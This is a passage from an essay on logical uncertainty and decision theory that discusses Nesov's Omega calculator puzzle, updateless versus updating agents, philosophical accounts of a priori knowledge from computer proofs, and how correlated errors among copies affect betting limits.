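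Omega then appears and asks you about the worlds where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. In all of those worlds, Omega will ignore what you do and fill in the answer you choose now. Which answer should you choose?

One reader thought Omega should clearly write "even". The reader argued that you are 99 per cent sure that Q is even, and Q is the same formula in the other worlds, so the calculator has probably made a mistake there.

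The prior favours the opposite answer.

| Q | Display | Prior credence |
|---|---|---|
| even | "even" | 0.495 |
| even | "odd" | 0.005 |
| odd | "even" | 0.005 |
| odd | "odd" | 0.495 |

Your instruction to Omega affects only the two rows in which the display reads "odd". The right answer is "even" in the row with a credence of 0.005 and "odd" in the row with a credence of 0.495, so an agent with frozen credences has Omega write "odd". Its sheets then agree with the calculator everywhere and have a 99 per cent chance of being right, whereas writing "even" everywhere would be right half the time.

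Another reader noticed that updating on the display doesn't clearly lead to "even" either. Q has the same parity in every world, so either Q is even and the calculator erred in the other worlds, which make up 1 per cent of the total, or Q is odd and the calculator erred in yours, and the other worlds make up 99 per cent. If you want as many correct sheets as possible and your credence that Q is even is 0.99, the expected share of correct sheets is 0.99 × 0.01 for writing "even" and 0.01 × 0.99 for writing "odd", so the two are tied. The reader preferred "odd" out of caution, because a wrong answer would then spoil fewer sheets.

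So the odds in favour of "odd" are 99 to 1 using the prior and 1 to 1 after updating. Someone who updates and imagines a single other world, ignoring how common such worlds would be if Q were odd, gets odds of 1 to 99.

Some readers thought the answer depended on how the other worlds came about. If Omega took a world like yours and changed only what the display showed, the new display would carry no information about Q, and you should still say "even". If Omega corrected a fault inside the calculator, you should say "odd". Nesov clarified that he meant every possible world in which the calculator shows "odd" on that occasion, and the table uses that meaning.

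Another reader asked whether it matters that the test is about mathematics, and gave the example of a coin shaken in a sealed box and read by an unreliable scanner. The scanner shows "heads", and Omega asks about the worlds in which the coin landed the same way but the scanner showed "tails". Nesov saw no difference, since one could even put Q in the box and hide a person with a calculator inside the scanner. He had chosen a formula because people usually expect logical knowledge to hold everywhere. Someone who has proved that Q is even will rely on this when thinking about any other world, however different it is from their own.

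### A proof in place of the calculator

Nesov tested that expectation with a variant. In your own world, you find that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion times, such as a very carefully checked proof. In the other worlds, you have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". The prior credence is 0.45 that Q is odd and this calculator shows "odd", and 0.05 that Q is even and it shows "odd". An agent with frozen credences still has Omega write "odd", so it trusts the old calculator over its own proof.

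Nesov concluded that logical knowledge, like knowledge from a display, seems to apply only to the event that produced it. One reader of the original puzzle joked that he would work out the answer with pen and paper. An agent with frozen credences can do that, but the result is one more input, and it gives no reason to overrule the old calculators in worlds where they show something else.

In this variant, updating no longer leads to a tie. An agent that treats its proof as a calculation has a credence of about one in a trillion that Q is odd. Even after accounting for how much more common "odd" displays would be if Q were odd, it favours "even" by about a hundred billion to one, while the agent with frozen credences favours "odd" by 9 to 1.

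Nesov's verdict assumes that choices should be judged from the prior, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that standard. DiGiovanni, for instance, could say that he has no reason to care about sheets in worlds he has ruled out. Nesov acknowledged that the updateless analysis is also incomplete, because it tells you how to bet but doesn't explain the obvious sense in which you come to know the answer when you look at the display.

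The variant also needs a method of proof that can go wrong. If Q is odd, Omega has to work out what you would say after apparently proving that Q is even, which is possible only if your proof contains a mistake. With a perfect method, Omega would have to consider an impossible event, as in the mugging that depends on a digit of π.

### Heads, paper and error rates

A participant in the discussion of Nesov's puzzle doubted that the simplest dividing line, between what happens inside the agent's head and what happens outside it, would separate two kinds of knowledge. To decide whether 2 + 2 is even, he might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, or run through a short proof. Both methods rely on his brain, which he regarded as another imperfect calculator. If a counterfactual version of him got a different answer with its brain, he would want that version's test sheet to match its own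 answer.

Written arithmetic alternates between reasoning and observation. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper writes down partial products and later reads them back. Each reading is an observation of marks outside the head, but we would still say that the person worked out the answer. If they multiplied the numbers mentally, they would have to remember the partial products, and their memory might be less reliable than the paper.

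Certainty does not distinguish reasoning from reading an instrument. People make slips in arithmetic, referees miss errors in proofs, and a modern calculator errs far less often than its user. If reasoning had to be infallible, people would hardly ever reason, and any lower standard of reliability that admitted mental arithmetic would also admit a good calculator.

A threshold would also have the agent update only on its most reliable displays, where updating causes the largest mistakes. In the bet with many copies, an agent that updates will accept a loss of up to roughly the square of the correct limit. With a calculator that errs once in a million uses, the correct limit is about $1 million and the limit after updating is about $1 trillion.

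Nesov partly agreed with the participant who compared his own brain to a calculator. But he said that an agent needs some procedure for thinking about how its methods might fail, and that at this level it simply carries out the procedure. He thought logic belonged at this level, but said he wasn't sure how to combine this with the point about fallible brains.

The participant had suggested something similar. An agent choosing between two policies may wonder whether Q is even and give that a probability, but it doesn't do the same for the question of which policy has the higher expected utility. It calculates the answer and acts on it, although an onlooker might worry about whether the agent was calculating correctly.

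This distinction is real, and an agent with frozen logical credences relies on it, but it isn't the same as the distinction between brains and calculators. An agent can be unsure of its own long division, and it can use the output of a separate arithmetic chip without questioning it.

### Computer proofs and a priori knowledge

Philosophers have similarly debated whether mathematics learned from a computer is known a priori (by reason alone) or a posteriori (from experience). Saul Kripke used the example of a computer that calculates whether a certain number is prime. Someone who accepts its answer without doing the calculation knows it a posteriori, because they rely on what they have learned about computers, but they could know the same fact a priori by doing the calculation themselves. Adam, in a student essay, disputes other examples of Kripke's but accepts that people can know some necessary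 truths in both ways.

If Kripke is right, an agent can't classify what it has learned as empirical or logical by its subject matter. X is a statement of pure mathematics whether the agent factors the number or reads the calculator's display, so the classification has to depend on how the agent learned X.

One could therefore separate proofs from testimony and count a calculator's output as testimony. The best-known test case is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them because the work was too much for a person. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians' knowledge of the theorem was empirical, because it relied on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results.

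According to Wong, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker contended that Tymoczko's view would make typical mathematical proofs empirical too. A calculator's result and a mathematician's proof would then both count as empirical.

Tyler Burge also puts them on the same side, but on the a priori side. He starts with memory. Suppose that halfway through a long proof you recall proving a lemma yesterday. You don't have to test your memory first. According to Burge, your ground for believing the lemma is the reasoning you remember, not a premise about how often your memory is right. Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their reasoning for them.

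Burge had already defended a related view of testimony: understanding what someone tells you gives you some warrant to believe it, even without independent evidence that they are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* describes his later treatment of computer-aided proof as an extension of that work. So for Burge, you can have a priori warrant for a claim whether you prove it yourself or hear it from a reliable source.

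Such a warrant can also be mistaken. According to a review of Burge's collected essays, *Cognition through Understanding*, he holds that the senses supply empirical warrant, while reflection and understanding supply a priori warrant, which later experience may overturn. The review adds that many beliefs have some support of both kinds. This is a sensible account of ordinary belief, but an agent that must either update or not update on a given result needs a more definite answer.

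Wong draws on Burge to argue that experience can have an "enabling" role without justifying a belief. You need your eyes to read a calculator's display, but you also need them to read a printed proof, and few people would say that reading a proof makes its conclusion empirical.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept Burge's view of the four-colour program but don't extend it to every computer. Appel and Haken understood what their program was doing at each stage, and it did what they would have done by hand. A neural network trained to recognise four-colourable graphs might pass every test, which would give a mathematician good inductive evidence for its verdicts. But the mathematician couldn't say how the network reached them, so the evidence would be empirical. Duede and Davey think the mathematician could still have a priori knowledge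 of a theorem if an opaque system produced a full proof, which a program that people understand then verified. This would hold even if the proof was too long for anyone to read.

To apply this test to the calculator bet, suppose half of the universes contain ordinary calculators, whose steps the agents could follow, and the other half contain sealed boxes that nobody understands. Both devices err once in a hundred uses. If understanding the device turned its output into reasoning, an agent that updates only on reasoning would risk up to $9,801 in the first kind of universe and $99 in the second. But the copies win and lose the same amounts in both, so the correct limit is $99 in both.

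A follower of Burge could reply that we are entitled to trust a source only while we have no reason to think it unreliable, and these agents know that their calculators sometimes fail. Once they use the error rate, they are relying on an empirical fact about a machine, so perhaps reading the display isn't reasoning after all. This seems fair, but the same would then be true of mental arithmetic for an agent that knows its own goes wrong once in a hundred times, so either both count as reasoning or neither does.

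None of this counts against Burge's, Kripke's, or Duede and Davey's accounts of knowledge. They asked what justifies a mathematical belief, and a justified belief can still lead to a bad bet when an agent also adds up its copies' winnings.

### The agent's input channel

An engineer might ignore these questions and count whatever reaches the agent through its sensors as observation, and whatever happens between its inputs and outputs as calculation. The commenter who defended updating on calculations had defined the compromise this way.

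Soto answered that there is no sharp distinction between computational and empirical information, and cited W. V. Quine's essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". Quine rejected a strict division between statements that are true because of what they mean and those that are true because of how the world is. He pictured our beliefs as a connected web that meets experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, we can choose which beliefs to change, and even the laws of logic could be revised.

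Soto wasn't sure this philosophical problem would cause practical trouble. He was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that all sufficiently advanced agents would classify information the same way. The commenter had looked up Quine's essay and still saw no fuzziness. The commenter also didn't see why agents had to agree on a classification, since they could discuss borderline cases. The commenter asked for an example, but Soto was short of time and didn't give one in that exchange.

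The commenter seems right that Quine's argument doesn't directly apply. Quine's argument is about which statements experience could lead us to revise, while the commenter's definition is about how a signal reaches a particular machine. We can label a wire as an input without knowing whether arithmetic is true by definition.

Suppose an engineer opens each copy's casing, puts its calculator inside and connects it to the processor. The calculators still err independently once in a hundred uses. By the commenter's definition, a result that used to arrive through a camera is now an internal calculation, so each agent's limit rises from $99 to $9,801. But the agents have no more evidence about X than before, and the group's results haven't changed. The definition is clear, but it makes the agents' odds depend on where the calculator is mounted.

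Abram Demski approaches the boundary through radical probabilism, a view developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On the orthodox Bayesian view, your credences change only when you become certain of some observation and condition on it. Jeffrey denied that there must always be such an observation. Demski illustrates the disagreement with an imagined dialogue in which you see a cloth in dim light and become 80 per cent confident that it is red. It is hard to say what you became certain of. You have no detailed knowledge of the light that reached your eyes, and your retina processes the signal, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes it again. Jeffrey called the search for a point at which the signal has finally been observed "inner-outer hocus pocus".

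Demski says he wouldn't find this very interesting without logical uncertainty. An agent might apply a rule of thumb to a large number and conclude that it is very probably prime. Its credence has changed without any new observation, and it couldn't have predicted the change without doing the calculation. Demski's Jeffrey argues that once a theory allows changes of this kind, it can't really separate sensory observations from the agent's other propositions.

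The arithmetic supports part of this. An agent can measure the strength of any piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if X were true than if X were false. This ratio is 99 to 1 for a display that errs once in a hundred uses, and for a mental calculation with the same error rate. If a lone agent uses both, gets "true" both times and has no reason to expect the two to go wrong together, it multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 9,801 to 1. Each updating copy accepts these same odds after reading only one display.

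In Demski's example, you want to know whether an artefact is of human or alien origin. A metallurgist's tests favour a human origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours an alien origin by 2 to 1. Together they favour a human origin by 2 to 1, so if you started at 3 to 1 for a human origin, you end at 6 to 1. You can do this without knowing what either expert saw or how they reasoned, as long as you think their judgements are independent of each other and of your earlier information.

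The orthodox side of Demski's dialogue defends the boundary by arguing that even if a camera is unreliable, a definite string of bits eventually reaches the main program, which can treat those bits as its observations. It adds that engineers can control faults in the program's own hardware by repeating each computation on separate machines. A reader of Demski's argument agreed that there must be machinery that performs the update, and placed the boundary there. Demski replied that he liked Jeffrey's idea of removing the boundary but hadn't seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it. Demski's argument therefore shows that an agent can combine evidence from thinking and from looking by the same rules, but it doesn't show that a designer can do without a place where inputs enter.

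In the same discussion, Demski remarked that a logical inductor eventually trusts its later credences if they are defined mathematically, as the output of a certain program. It doesn't have the same trust in whatever its computer produces tomorrow, because a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation. A result that an agent gets by running its own program is therefore also a reading from a physical device, which can fail differently for different copies of the agent.

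### Mistakes made together and mistakes made separately

The following comparison is this reference's own calculation. It uses the same calculator bet with many copies, changing only where the copies do the sum and how their mistakes are related.

First, suppose the copies work out X in their heads, and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that reverses its answer. As many of them get "true" as when they used separate calculators, so the correct limit is still $99, and a copy that updates on its own result still risks up to $9,801.

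Suppose the copies never make random slips, but all learned the same false multiplication fact at school, and it reverses the answer to one problem in a hundred. They don't know which fact is wrong. On any problem, the copies are either all right or all wrong. A copy that gets "true" therefore expects all the others to bet with it whether X is true or false, as if they had all read one display. Its limit after updating is $99, which is correct.

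| How the copies get their answers | Correct limit | Limit after updating |
|---|---|---|
| in their heads, with independent slips | $99 | $9,801 |
| from separate calculators with independent faults | $99 | $9,801 |
| in their heads, with one shared false belief | $99 | $99 |
| from one calculator that they all read | $99 | $99 |

In an intermediate case, the copies are right or wrong together on half of all problems and err independently on the other half, and they can't tell which kind of problem they have. The overall error rate is still one in a hundred. The updating agent's limit is then about $195, or about $900 if the copies err together on only one problem in ten. The correct limit is still $99 in both cases, because the average number of bettors doesn't depend on whether the copies' mistakes coincide.

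In this bet, the double count depends on whether copies facing the same question can get different answers. Knowing whether a calculation takes place inside or outside the agent is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent counts its evidence twice.

A defender of the line could answer that location is still a good guide. Exact copies that run the same program on the same input will make the same mistakes, so they can safely update on their results. Instruments scattered across a universe are much more likely to fail independently. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for digital agents with reliable hardware. It doesn't cover programs that use random numbers, as some fast tests for prime numbers do, unless all the copies draw the same numbers. It also doesn't cover copies that divide up the work, as in the example of two provable statements, where the agent double-counts even though no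 copy makes a mistake.

The defender could also point out that very reliable reasoning would rarely lead to a bad bet. If an agent's mental arithmetic fails once in a trillion times, updating does harm only when someone offers a bet that risks more than about a trillion dollars for each dollar of possible gain. This is a good practical reason not to worry about most short calculations, but it would also apply to an equally reliable calculator.

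The defender could also redraw the line between inputs and reasoning. An agent could treat the noisy steps of its own thinking as inputs, and count as reasoning only the steps that would come out the same for every copy. It would then freeze its credence in X after a mental calculation with independent errors, and break even at $99. The practical reasons for allowing logical updates, such as not discouraging an agent from thinking clearly, would still apply to the remaining steps. A well-built computer could count nearly all of its arithmetic as reasoning, but a person who is liable to slip in any long calculation would have to treat most of their mathematics as inputs.
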